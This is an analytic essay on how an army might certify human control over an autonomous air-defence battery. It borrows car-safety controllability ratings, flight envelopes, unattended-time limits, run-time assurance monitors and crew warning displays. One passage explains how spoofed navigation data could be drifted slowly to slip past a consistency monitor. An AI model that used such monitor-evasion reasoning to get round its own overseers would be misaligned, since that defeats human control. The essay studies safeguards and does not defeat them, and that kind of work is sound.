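A type rating does not tie a pilot to particular colleagues. Two pilots who have never met can fly an airliner together because the airline has taught them the same procedures. This usually works, but new pairs may be somewhat more likely to make mistakes. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents to which the crew's actions had contributed. It knew how long the crew had flown together in 15 of them, and 11 of those 15 crews were on their first day as a pair. The sample is small, and on any given day a fair number of crews are new to each other.

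Armed forces qualify whole crews as well as individuals. Patriot crews in the US Army work through numbered "gunnery tables", which begin with individual skills and lead up to evaluated crew drills in simulated air battles. US warship crews earn separate certifications for tasks such as seamanship and air defence. So the examiners, simulators and records that a team certificate would need already exist. Whether a qualification is evidence of control depends on what the examiners ask the crew to do. If every alert in the drill is genuine, as in the rote training of Patriot crews before 2003, a crew can qualify without ever having to disagree with the machine.

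### Twenty drivers and a pull on the wheel

Unlike military examiners, the car industry has a numerical scale for people's ability to cope with a machine's errors. The scale comes from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, a standard that covers electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced vehicles.

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes how engineers first list the ways a system could malfunction. A lane-keeping assistant, for example, might pull the steering wheel to the right on a straight road. They then rate each dangerous situation for severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often it arises) and controllability. Controllability means the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm. The controllability classes have numerical boundaries, except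 for C0, which covers events that are controllable in general.

| Class | Share of drivers able to avoid harm | Drivers who must all succeed in a test, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99% or more | 299, to show at least 99% |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | 29, to show at least 90% |
| C3 | Less than 90% | None, since this is the worst class |

The sample sizes follow from the same formula as the crew's 59 clean trials, but in practice the industry accepts 20 drivers for class C2. Galaske, Farid and Bengler describe the rule in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*. Twenty ordinary drivers face the malfunction in a simulator or a real car, and the system passes if every driver meets all the criteria set beforehand. By the same formula, 20 successes support a figure of only about 86%, slightly below the 90% that defines the class.

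The rule comes from an industry code of practice for driver assistance. That code grew out of three European research projects between 1998 and 2008, according to EUCAR's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022). According to the driver assistance code, a test with 299 drivers takes too much effort, and Galaske and colleagues say that such studies can realistically prove controllability only at the 90% level. Small tests are also unreliable. A malfunction that 99% of drivers can handle would fail about 18% of 20-driver tests, while one that only 90% can handle would pass about 12%.

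Engineers combine a C2 rating with severity and exposure to decide how reliable the machine has to be. The rating does not certify that drivers are in control. For a frequent situation that could kill someone, class C3 leads to the strictest safety level, which allows about one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours. Class C2 lowers the requirement by one level and allows ten times as many failures, so the manufacturer can spend less on reliability when the driver is more likely to cope.

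An army could borrow this reasoning for the coastal battery. Examiners would list the battery's possible errors, such as a false missile track or an airliner that appears to descend, and for each, estimate what share of crews could stop the engagement in time. If few could, the army would set stricter requirements for the machine or forbid automatic fire. This method avoids a single verdict on whether the battery is "under control". But it gives the developer a reason to overrate the crew, since a good rating makes the machine cheaper to build, so someone else should run the trials.

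The approach becomes harder to apply as vehicles take over more of the driving. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that the rating will rise to C3 for cars that largely drive themselves, since the person inside may be unable to take over. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the standard cannot apply directly to a vehicle without a driver. Several of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They propose rating how well the vehicle can bring itself to a safe state in the time available. They would reject any rating reported without its conditions, time limit, definition of failure, sample size and lower confidence bound.

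Shinde and colleagues also compare the class that engineers claim based on the design with the class that tests support in a particular situation. For example, a truck designed to pull onto the shoulder can't do so when it's blocked. If the evidence falls one class short of the claim, the developer must qualify the claim, test further or restrict where the truck drives. If it falls two classes short, the claim is invalid for that situation. The same comparison would work for a battery whose developer claims that nearly every crew can cancel a false engagement. If trials in a crowded sky show that fewer than 90% can, the claim fails for crowded skies, however well the abort command works.

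Weapons crews are easier to assess than drivers in one way and harder in another. A car manufacturer has to infer from 20 people how millions of strangers will behave, while an army with a dozen crews can choose, train and test every one. But a driver who feels the pull on the steering wheel knows that something is wrong, and a crew may get no such warning, because a false track may look exactly like a true one.

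A panel of experienced officers who watch the crew work might seem a cheaper substitute for testing every crew. The car industry's code allows expert reviews, and Galaske and colleagues tested them in a BMW driving simulator. They compared 19 BMW staff who had taken part in controllability assessments with 33 people who had little or no experience of driver assistance. Each participant faced four critical situations twice and rated how disturbing each was. The situations included a sudden steering pull and an obstacle avoidable only by braking.

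If the experts had been better judges, their ratings should have agreed more closely, but they did so significantly in only one of the eight comparisons. The experts tended to give more severe ratings, which could make a panel useful for weeding out bad designs early. The study measured opinions about malfunctions, not whether drivers avoided a crash, so it is indirect evidence about officers judging a crew. Still, it gives no reason to think that a few experts could replace a larger number of trials.

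### What the certificate would list

A certified configuration is the exact combination of machine, people and procedures that an approval covers. The coastal battery's configuration might look like this.

| Item | What the certificate would state | Change that should void it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The version on every computer | A change to tracking, identification, firing or displays | Technicians, from the system log |
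| Settings | Permitted modes, target criteria and launcher states | A combination that nobody has tested | The crew, if the console shows it |
| Equipment | Which radars, identification systems and data links must work | The loss of any of them | The crew, unless the fault is silent |
| Crew qualification | Each operator's training and latest check | An expired check or a long gap in practice | The unit's training staff |
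| Staffing | Which posts need a person, and for how long a shift | An empty post, or a newcomer in a key one | The battery commander |
| Procedures | Who checks what, and in which order | A dropped check or an added call | Often nobody |
| Rules of engagement | Permitted targets and required confirmations | Wider permission to fire, or less time to decide | The headquarters that issues them |

Several accidents began with a change of this type. The captain of the Vincennes reassigned his officers, and commanders in Iraq combined Patriot's automatic mode with launchers on standby. A certificate like this one would have required somebody to ask whether the approval still held with each change. They might have decided that it did, since both changes looked sensible at the time.

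If every change voided the certificate, it would never be valid for long. A workable rule is that a change should void the certificate when it could shorten the time the crew has, lengthen the time it needs, widen what the battery may fire at, or remove information the crew relies on. The order to call headquarters before judging a track meets this test because it cut the crew's time from 50 seconds to 15, while a new colour for the map's coastline probably doesn't. American aviation regulators grade the training that pilots need when a manufacturer alters an aircraft, from reading a bulletin to practising in a full simulator, and an army could grade its retests similarly. ISO's car-safety standard also covers alterations to existing systems.

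The people who decide how much retraining a change requires have to know about the change. American regulators allowed pilots of the previous Boeing 737 to move to the 737 MAX after a short computer-based course. The officials who set that requirement did not know that Boeing had extended the automatic nose-down system to low speeds. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the officials, although a jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud. Aviation had a careful procedure for deciding which changes required new training, but it failed because Boeing withheld this change from the people applying it.

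A military certifier would face the same difficulty with changes its own side makes. Headquarters knows when it has rewritten the rules of engagement, but the staff officer who drafts them may not think of this as altering an approved weapon. The army could fix that by requiring every new set of orders to go to the certifying authority. Changes in procedure are harder to deal with, because the drift Snook described is gradual and there is no particular day on which the certificate should lapse. An observer from another unit might notice the drift sooner than the crew would.

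It is also unclear who should belong to the certified team. The Gettysburg depended on the carrier's aircraft, the radar plane overhead and the strike group's watch officer. A certificate covering only the ship's crew would omit some of the people who controlled the shot. Including them would make the certificate far more realistic, but it would go out of date whenever a ship or squadron joined the group.

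### How long it would stay valid

Suppose the battery's crew has four posts and each person stays for two years, so two people leave in a typical year. The developer updates the software four times a year, and headquarters makes two major changes to the orders. Any of these eight events could void the certificate, and they occur every six and a half weeks on average. The figures are invented but not unrealistically high for a peacetime unit.

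A skilled replacement may still not know the machine. In 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew thought the ship had lost its steering, but they had transferred control to a different console. The Navy found that several of the sailors at the steering controls were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had a significantly different system, and had not received enough training to make up for the difference. A certificate that only counted the people on watch would not have revealed this problem, but one that tied each operator to a type of console, as a type rating ties a pilot to a type of aircraft, would have.

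People who stay in their posts also lose skills they do not use. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of skill decay and found that the loss grew with the time since practice and was greater for cognitive tasks than for physical ones. An operator who launches an interceptor in every drill but has not rejected a false track for a year may therefore still launch quickly but have become poor at rejecting false tracks.

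Defenders of team certification can answer much of this by proposing short-lived certificates. The Berlin workshop had already conceded that certification cannot be static, and airlines manage with annual checks and the 90-day rule. If each of the eight events required three days of requalification, the crew would spend 24 days a year on it. Air-defence crews have to train anyway, and an army could use part of that time for checks.

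A three-day check would find only serious problems, though. Suppose it includes five false tracks and the crew must reject them all. A crew that fails to reject one false track in five would still pass about a third of the time. Examiners could combine results from successive checks for a larger sample, but they would have to assume that the new operators and software had made little difference, which is what the check is supposed to test.

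A ship can stay in service after its crew's certifications expire. In 2017 the GAO reported that 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had lapsed, including some for seamanship. The share had risen more than fivefold in about two years. The Navy knew this from its own records but kept the ships at sea because commanders had more missions than ready crews.

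If missiles are on the way, a commander will use the battery even if the certificate has lapsed, and probably should. The lapse could still be useful. If the commander knows that a new operator has not qualified for automatic mode, the battery can switch to a mode in which a person authorises each shot, provided there is time. If there is not, a named senior officer could accept the risk in writing, which would at least prevent exceptions from becoming routine without anyone deciding that they should.

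When orders change overnight, there is no time even for a short check, so the best option is to prepare in advance. The army could write several sets of rules of engagement in peacetime, qualify its crews on all of them and let headquarters choose as the situation changes. Airline crews similarly train for landings in thick fog that they may not meet for months. This works if the planners have guessed roughly what headquarters will want. For the coastal battery, someone would have had to think of airliners while the crew was still practising against ballistic missiles.

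## Can approval be limited to the conditions in which control was shown?

The coastal battery's trials showed that one crew could control it on a range, under orders to fire automatically only at ballistic missiles. The army could approve automatic fire for those conditions only, instead of preparing crews for every set of orders that headquarters might issue. This approval would define an operating envelope, which is the set of limits on place, time, target type and conditions within which an authority approves a system for use. The battery could still go to the coast, but a person would have to authorise each shot there until the army had run trials beneath an air route.

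### Flight envelopes and driving domains

The term comes from aviation. An airliner stalls if it flies too slowly, and its structure may fail if it flies too fast or manoeuvres too hard. Manufacturers work out these limits by calculation and flight tests, and list the limits on speed, weight and altitude in the flight manual for pilots to follow. The limits depend on one another. For example, the gap between the lowest and highest safe speeds narrows as the aircraft climbs into thinner air.

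Most of these limits include a margin. Test pilots fly faster than airline pilots may, and the wing must carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. Crosswinds are often an exception, because many manuals give the strongest crosswind in which test pilots happened to land. That does not show what a stronger wind would do. If an army approved a battery for four missiles at once because its trials stopped at four, nobody would know whether the crew could have handled six or had barely managed four.

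Car makers use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. When Mercedes-Benz first sold its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022, the car could drive itself only on suitable stretches of motorway, in daylight and dense traffic, at up to 60 km/h. When those conditions are about to end, the system signals the driver to take over, and it brakes the car to a stop if the driver does not respond within ten seconds.

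The Dutch human-factors researcher Jan Maarten Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, objects that companies have tested self-driving cars mostly in sunny California and Arizona, which hardly represent other places. A company can deal with this by limiting its cars to the conditions in which it has tested them and widening those limits as it gathers evidence. Waymo carried passengers in driverless taxis on city streets for years before it took them onto freeways. An army could widen the limits on a weapon's use in the same way, although it would gather evidence much more slowly.

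### What a weapon's envelope would limit

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes what such limits could be for weapons. It starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, moment or place of an attack. The weapon fires when something in its surroundings matches a stored profile. These limits would make the result more predictable. For the coastal battery, they might be as follows.

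| Limit on | Example for the battery | What the limit relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Automatic fire only at ballistic missiles | Telling a missile from an aircraft |
| Duration | Automatic mode ends after ten minutes | Little changing within ten minutes |
| Area | Fire only into a sector over the sea | A correct position reading |
| Effects | No more than four interceptors per activation | Knowing where debris will fall |
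| Surroundings | Authorities close the air route first | Every pilot hearing and obeying the notice |
| Supervision | Two operators watch, and either can stop a shot | Attention, time and a working link |

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits built into the weapon will often be enough by themselves. A warship or an incoming missile is military by nature, so a commander can reasonably assume it will still be a lawful target in ten minutes. But a bridge may be a lawful target only while the enemy is using it, and a weapon that recognises bridges can't detect when that use ends. They therefore call for human supervision in all but the most static and predictable surroundings.

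The limits can also compensate for one another. If the enemy is likely to jam the link to the operators, for instance, Boulanin and colleagues would restrict the target types more tightly and add a fail-safe that deactivates the weapon. They tried out combinations of limits on fictional land, sea and air scenarios at a workshop in Stockholm and concluded that probably no single combination suits every situation. An army would therefore have to draw up a set of limits for each weapon and each kind of place.

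Landmines are a discouraging precedent for limiting a weapon's surroundings. Nobody can supervise a mine, so armies put up fences and warning signs to keep civilians away. Boulanin and colleagues report that these measures proved ineffective, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. A mine can remain dangerous long after its fence has fallen and the army has left. Keeping an air route closed is easier, because controllers can watch it on radar and the closure has to last only while the battery is in automatic mode.

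### Control before launch and after it

An envelope gives people control mainly in advance, by restricting what the weapon may do later. Schraagen thinks this is the normal form of control over autonomous weapons. He draws an analogy with the economist Herbert Simon's argument that people are never fully rational and reason within the limits of their memory and attention. Similarly, he writes, no existing weapon is fully autonomous, and all have "bounded autonomy". People decide the mission and set its constraints, which he calls mission autonomy. The machine then selects and attacks targets within those constraints, which he calls platform autonomy. On this view, a missile aimed at one ship and a munition that circles in search of radars are both under human control, but the munition has wider bounds.

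Eggert, who contributed to the same book as Schraagen, *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, objects that control before activation does not remove the need for control afterwards. People might program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, she writes, but the machine later selects the individuals, and it may not be clear why it selected one person rather than another.

Schraagen replies that people can still intervene in most weapons after activation. The exceptions he names are the Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives into radars, and possibly the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone that reportedly recognises 64 types of military object. He asks why anyone would want control over a Harpy after launch unless they distrusted its target criteria or its testing. He adds that proper testing should reveal whether a weapon departs from the constraints people set, and that commanders would not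 accept one that does.

But a commander who trusts both the criteria and the tests may still have reason to want control after launch. The enemy may park the radar beside a hospital while the munition is in the air. The commander would then want to call the munition back, even though it was doing exactly what its programmers intended.

Schraagen's reply also relies heavily on testing. In the same chapter, he imagines a commander deciding whether to use a system that another country developed. Experts say it passed its tests, but the commander cannot be sure the test conditions resembled the battlefield. For *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, Schipper (2025) studied policy documents and interviewed eleven people who work on these questions in or around the Dutch army. The thesis lists three persistent weaknesses in oversight, including the limited feasibility of a robust legal review before use.

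Eggert's objection matters less when little can change between activation and impact. Suppose a commander checks a patch of countryside, finds no civilians, and activates a weapon that may attack only there and only for three minutes. A car at 60 km/h covers three kilometres in that time, so the commander also needs to know what is on the roads up to three kilometres outside the patch. If the weapon may search for six hours, a car could arrive from 360 kilometres away. Even three minutes is a long time for a battery beneath an air route, because an airliner at 800 km/h covers 40 kilometres in that time.

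In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a paper for the robot arms control committee ICRAC, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that a person should choose every target by default. They want states to agree on any exceptions, rather than leaving each commander to decide how wide the bounds are. Each exception would be an "if-then" rule. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part specifies how much human control it needs.

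| What the program does | What a person does | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or suggests targets | Chooses the target | By default |
| Selects a target | Approves each attack | For targets that people chose while planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| Selects and attacks | Watches and can stop it | For purely defensive systems, such as those that intercept shells and rockets |
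| Selects and attacks | Sets the mission beforehand | Not at all, with one narrow exception |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's narrow exception concerns what they call boxed autonomy, where people confine the weapon to an area and a period and then leave it alone. They accept this only if the box is so small that every targeting decision can be traced to a person. In their example, an operator who fires several homing missiles at a particular line of tanks has chosen the tanks, even if the missiles determine which of them hits which tank. The British Brimstone missile can also search a "kill box" that the operator has marked on the ground. Because the missile cannot circle and wait, the operator must believe that there are targets inside, but has not picked any of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case and would not allow it as an exception.

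Schraagen would presumably count both uses as human control within bounds. The disagreement is about whether a decision to attack whatever enemy vehicles are in a box is also a decision about each vehicle. It comes close to being one if the operator has just watched the box on video and seen only tanks, but not if the operator is relying on an hour-old report of tanks in the area, because the missile's sensors will then be the first to detect what is there.

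An operating limit led the Royal Air Force to change its Brimstone missile for use in Afghanistan. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early version that could operate only in autonomous mode was judged incompatible with the campaign's rules of engagement. In 2007 the air force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile that a person could guide to a chosen target with a laser.

Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, the coastal battery would need two sets of limits. Against missiles it is purely defensive, so it would only need a crew that watches it and can stop it. An aircraft has people on board, and the sky beneath an air route is not free of civilians, so a person would have to choose each aircraft that the battery attacks. But the battery has to classify a track as a missile or an aircraft before it can apply the right rule. In 2003 a Patriot battery classified a Tornado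 as a missile, so a rule that allowed automatic fire only at missiles would not have protected the jet.

### Limits on the crew's workload

An envelope that covered only the weapon and its surroundings could permit a situation that no crew can manage. Boulanin and colleagues name some of the human factors, including people's physical and cognitive limits, how well they understand the system and how they divide the work. An authority would have to turn these factors into numbers that somebody can check before it could make them part of an approval.

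For the battery, the invented timings used so far can be written as one condition:

*n* × *s* + *c* ≤ *W* − 40

*n* is the number of tracks that arrive together, *s* is the number of seconds the crew needs for each, and *c* is the time lost to outside calls and slow communications. *W* is the warning before impact, of which the radar's processing and the interceptor's flight take 40 seconds. With 90 seconds' warning and no delays, the practised crew can judge four tracks, as before. If the operators sit far away and the link delays the picture and their commands by five seconds each, *c* is 10 and they can judge only three. No single limit is enough because the permitted number of tracks depends on the warning, the crew and the link, much as an aircraft's permitted speed depends on its altitude.

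The condition covers one burst of tracks after a quiet period. In a long raid, tracks keep arriving while the crew is still working on earlier ones. A crew that needs 12 seconds a track can judge at most five a minute, but it will fall behind well before tracks arrive at that rate. If tracks arrive at random and the crew takes them in order, a standard queueing formula gives the average delays.

| Tracks per minute | Average wait before the crew starts | Average time until it finishes |
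|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 4 | 24 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 4.5 | 54 seconds | 66 seconds |

The crew has 50 seconds for each track. At 4.5 tracks a minute it is still working below its maximum rate, but the average track waits at least 50 seconds before anyone looks at it. Even at four a minute, when the average wait looks acceptable, some tracks will wait too long because several arrive together. An authority might therefore approve automatic fire for up to three tracks a minute and require the crew to hand over part of its sector above that rate.

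Approval would also need to set a minimum amount of rest for the crew. American airline pilots, for example, must get at least ten hours' rest before a period of duty, whatever aircraft they fly. A tired battery crew might need 16 seconds to judge each track instead of 12, so it could judge only three tracks in 50 seconds instead of four. The army would have to measure the effect of tiredness on its own crews, preferably at the end of a night shift.

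Approval could also be limited to a certain crew size. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need five people, because the formula is based on the idea that one person can't watch the target, the surroundings and the machine at the same time. Armed forces that want one operator to direct many drones will find this expensive.

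### How long a weapon may run unattended

People can't watch a weapon all the time, so an envelope could also limit how long they may leave it unattended. The human-factors researcher Chris Miller has proposed a measure called ethical neglect tolerance, which is the time a system may run unattended before the risk of a forbidden outcome passes a threshold. It adapts the older robotics concept of neglect tolerance, which is how long a robot keeps working well after its operator turns to something else.

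Suppose the forbidden outcome is an attack on a civilian aircraft, and its chance per minute, called the hazard rate, is a constant *h*. The risk over *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*ht*), which reaches 1% when *t* is about 0.01/*h*. That takes about 20 minutes at a hazard rate of 0.0005 per minute, and about two minutes at 0.005.

These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. A hazard rate of 0.0005 a minute would mean an attack on a civilian aircraft about every 33 hours, and no army would keep such a battery in automatic mode. Real hazard rates are seldom known. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below even 0.0005 a minute, testers would need about 100 hours of operation in conditions like those of the mission, without a forbidden outcome.

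The hazard rate also changes during a mission. Suppose the battery runs unattended for ten minutes in a quiet sky at 0.0005, which uses half the permitted risk. Then a wave of airliners arrives and the rate rises to 0.005. The other half will now last one minute instead of ten. A supervisor with a timer set for 20 minutes would not know this, so the system would have to recalculate the remaining time as the traffic changed.

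A limit on each unattended period doesn't limit the risk of the whole mission. If a supervisor checks the system every 20 minutes, there are 72 unattended periods in a day, each with a 1% risk of a forbidden outcome. The chance of at least one such outcome during the day is then about 51%, unless the checks reveal trouble before it leads to an attack. If the error comes without warning, checking more often won't help. A commander would also need a limit on total running time and evidence that the checks work.

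The measure could also encourage an army to give one operator too many machines. A common rule of thumb in robotics divides the time a robot can run alone by the time the operator needs to attend to it, and adds one. If each battery can run alone for 20 minutes and a check takes two, one operator could look after 11 batteries. Murphy and Burke's formula, applied to 11 vehicles with one payload each, gives a crew of 23 people. The first calculation assumes that the machines will need attention one after another, but batteries along the same coast are likely to need it all at once when a raid begins.

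### When the limits do not hold

An envelope protects people only if somebody knows when the weapon is leaving it. Some limits are easy to check, such as the time since activation, but checking others depends on a sensor that may fail. The computers of many Airbus airliners normally prevent pilots from stalling the aircraft. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. Without a reliable speed reading, the autopilot disconnected and the computers dropped the stall protection. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Boulanin and colleagues cite the crash as an example of people coping badly when a machine abruptly hands back control.

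Some of a weapon's limits have no sensor to detect when they are crossed. The battery cannot detect whether the pilot of an approaching aircraft received the notice that closed the air route, or whether an operator has slept. Designers can automate detection for some limits, but for the rest an authority would have to rely on reports from people, who may be mistaken or busy.

An enemy can also deliberately force a weapon outside the conditions in which control was shown. Boulanin and colleagues note that an adversary who jams the communication link can make human supervision impossible. The army must therefore decide in advance what the weapon does when it loses the link. A self-driving car that loses track of the road can usually stop. But if an air-defence battery stops firing whenever it loses its link, the enemy can disable it with a jammer and then attack. If it keeps firing, the enemy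 can cut off its supervisors and send it decoys, or wait for it to hit an airliner. A better design would put operators close enough to use a cable, but that would expose them to the attack.

The enemy can exceed a limit on workload even more easily, by sending more missiles than the approval allows the crew to handle. The approval could name a fallback for this case, such as letting the battery fire automatically in a narrow sector where no airliner could be, while the crew judges the remaining tracks itself. The fallback would need its own trials.

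A commander may also set a limit aside, as happened in 1991, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Scuds despite the Army's earlier instruction not to. Such an exception can be repeated in different conditions. Patriot units used the mode again in 2003, when there were far more friendly aircraft than missiles in the sky. The lack of a disaster in 1991 was some evidence that automatic fire was safe against Scuds, but very little evidence that it was safe in crowded airspace.

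Engineers could keep a weapon within its approved conditions by building in a limit that no commander can lift. An accident in Florida in 2016 shows why a written limit may not be enough. A Tesla was steering itself on Autopilot when it hit a lorry crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The manual said that Autopilot was for highways without crossing traffic, but drivers could still use it on other roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that drivers might go on misusing such systems unless the cars restricted their use to the conditions they were designed for.

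A locked limit is harder to justify on a weapon than on a car, because the people who set it may have misjudged what the crew would face. If a car will not drive itself on an unsuitable road, most drivers can steer it themselves, but a crew whose battery will not fire automatically at a fifth missile may have no defence against it. The army could lock the limits that protect people not involved in the fighting, such as a ban on automatic fire into an open air route, and let a commander lift those that mainly protect its own forces. This division is imperfect because the battery also protects civilians in the city behind it.

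## Can loss of control be detected while the weapon is in use?

Run-time monitoring means checking, automatically or by people, that a weapon and its crew are still within the approved limits while the weapon is in use. Some checks on the coastal battery would take less than a second, while others would need a week of engagements or a year of service.

| Time scale | What is observed | Who or what compares it with the approval | What can happen next | Main weakness |
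|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Positions, timers, number of tracks, speed of decisions | Software on the weapon, or the crew | A change of mode, or a warning | It may come too late to help |
| Days to weeks | Logs, recordings, near-miss reports | The unit's officers and analysts | Retraining, or a temporary restriction | People may not report or look |
| Months to years | Trends, repeated trials, new tasks | The authority that approved the weapon | Renewed, narrower or withdrawn approval | Renewal can become routine |

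### A simple monitor for a complex machine

Engineers can't always show in advance that complex software will behave. Aviation has a way to use such software anyway, called run-time assurance, in which a simple program watches the complex one and overrules it when necessary. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard, offers this as an alternative to proving the software safe during design. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a paper about the drafting of that edition, trace the idea back to 1998 and describe how the parts work together:

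1. The complex function, such as an autopilot that uses machine learning, flies the aircraft.
2. A safety monitor continuously checks the aircraft's behaviour, the complex function's output, or both.
3. When the behaviour crosses a trigger threshold, the monitor operates a switch that cuts off the complex function.
4. A recovery function takes over. It may fly less efficiently, but it has to keep the aircraft safe.

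One of the standard's examples is a system that the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014 to stop them from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If only an immediate recovery can prevent a crash, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and the aircraft went into a dive, but the system pulled it out. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

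This is good evidence that a simple monitor can work in service. However, the monitor on the F-16 usually overrules the pilot, whereas one on a weapon would overrule the software that selects and attacks targets.

Run-time assurance reduces how much an authority has to certify. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the assurance standard that the complex function's task requires, but the complex function itself does not have to. An army could leave the battery's target-recognition software uncertified and certify a small program that blocks any shot outside a permitted sector. The program would enforce a limit that people had set in advance, but it would not detect whether the crew understood what was happening inside the sector.

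The monitor also needs trustworthy data. An enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals could lead a munition out of its permitted area, and a monitor that used the same signals would not detect this. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore describe an input manager, which checks unverified data for consistency before the trusted parts use it. For example, it could compare the satellite position with one from onboard motion sensors. To avoid detection, the enemy would then have to change the false position slowly enough to keep the difference within the sensors' normal error.

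### Safe modes under attack

The aviation method requires, at every point where the complex function operates, a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid operation at that point. For the battery, the result might look like this.

| Problem | Can a monitor detect it? | What could the battery switch to? |
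|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode runs past its time limit | Yes, with a clock | Firing only when a person authorises the shot |
| An interceptor is leaving the permitted sector | Yes, if the position data are right | Destroying the interceptor in flight |
| More tracks arrive than the crew can judge | Yes, by counting them | Automatic fire in a sector without airliners, if there is one |
| The software takes an airliner for a missile | Only with independent information | Holding fire on that track |
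| The crew approves every shot by reflex | Not reliably | A slower procedure, if there is time |

Under this rule, the army could allow automatic fire near an air route only if the monitor had a separate source of information about airliners. A feed from civilian air traffic control could serve, but it would have to keep working under jamming.

Some weapons have a simple safe mode. In 1944 a torpedo fired by the American submarine Tang circled back and sank it. Later American torpedoes carried a device that shut them down if they turned back towards the submarine that launched them. Shutting down may let the target escape, but it protects the submarine's crew.

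From 2015 to 2017, NASA engineers extended run-time assurance to small drones, adding virtual fences and a forced-landing system. They also worked on when safety should take priority over the mission, and when protecting human life should take priority over saving the drone. These priorities give a clear answer when a drone is about to crash near people, but a less clear one for an air-defence battery, where both firing and holding fire may kill people.

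Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, a position paper from TNO, describe such a case. Armed drones are heading for a United Nations compound while refugees walk towards it from a nearby village. The commander uses an observation drone to see where the refugees are, and shoots down only the attackers that are not above them. Then the image disappears from her screen, although the counter-drone system can still receive the drone's data. She has three choices:

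- keep firing without knowing where the refugees are;
- cease fire, which exposes the compound and soon also the refugees arriving there;
- switch to fully automatic fire, which avoids drones above people but is less accurate than a skilled operator.

She chooses automatic fire, giving the machine more freedom after losing information, whereas the usual recovery function would give it less. The scenario is fictional, and her choice makes sense only because its designers have given the machine a reliable way to recognise people below a drone. Still, it shows why ceasing fire is not always safe. Ceasing fire at first mainly risks damage to a compound with armoured shelters, but within minutes it endangers refugees who cannot find shelter immediately.

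For a weapon under attack, a safe mode may only be the least harmful option available, and which option that is can change quickly. This weakens the case for run-time assurance in air defence. Engineers can trust a recovery function because it is simple, but one that weighs the risk to refugees against the risk to soldiers would not be simple. A commander could keep it simple by choosing the fallback before the mission, but that choice might no longer be the least harmful when the monitor triggers it.

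### A warning on the console

Unlike run-time assurance, the warning display that the Berlin workshop proposed would monitor the crew's ability to intervene as well as the machine's behaviour. There is no agreed way to measure that ability, but software could at least compare the time the crew needs to intervene with the time it has.

In the invented example used earlier, the practised crew has 50 seconds in all and needs 12 to judge each track, so four simultaneous tracks take 48 seconds. If a warning appears with the fourth track and takes four seconds to read, the warning itself prevents the crew from finishing in time. A warning at the third track would leave 14 seconds, perhaps enough to hand part of the sector to another battery, but it would often appear when no fourth track followed.

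A measure based on time alone would also miss a crew that approves shots by reflex. If the crew spent only two seconds on each track, the display would show plenty of time left. The software could warn when decisions are much faster than any proper check in the trials, but an experienced operator may recognise an obvious missile that quickly.

Car makers have a similar problem checking whether drivers are paying attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after regulators questioned whether its Autopilot system did enough to keep drivers engaged. The system had relied heavily on sensing force on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without watching the road. Cameras that track the driver's eyes are an improvement. On the Vincennes, an eye tracker might have detected that the captain's air-warfare adviser had not looked at the altitude before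 passing on the reports, but it could not have established whether he would have believed what he saw.

False alarms would be common even with a good measure. Suppose a crew loses control in 10 of 1,000 engagements. The display detects nine of these, but also gives a warning in 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only nine of the about 59 warnings are genuine, and the crew will probably learn to ignore them. The engineers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the display would then miss more real losses of control.

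Separate alarms can also sound close together. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms. Air-defence crews would be most likely to face so many alarms during a large raid, when they have the least time to read them.

The system also has to change mode in a way the crew can follow. If it leaves automatic mode whenever a fourth track appears and returns when one disappears, it could switch several times a minute, which engineers call chattering. They can prevent this by requiring the number of tracks to stay low for a while before the system switches back, but this keeps the battery in its fallback mode for longer.

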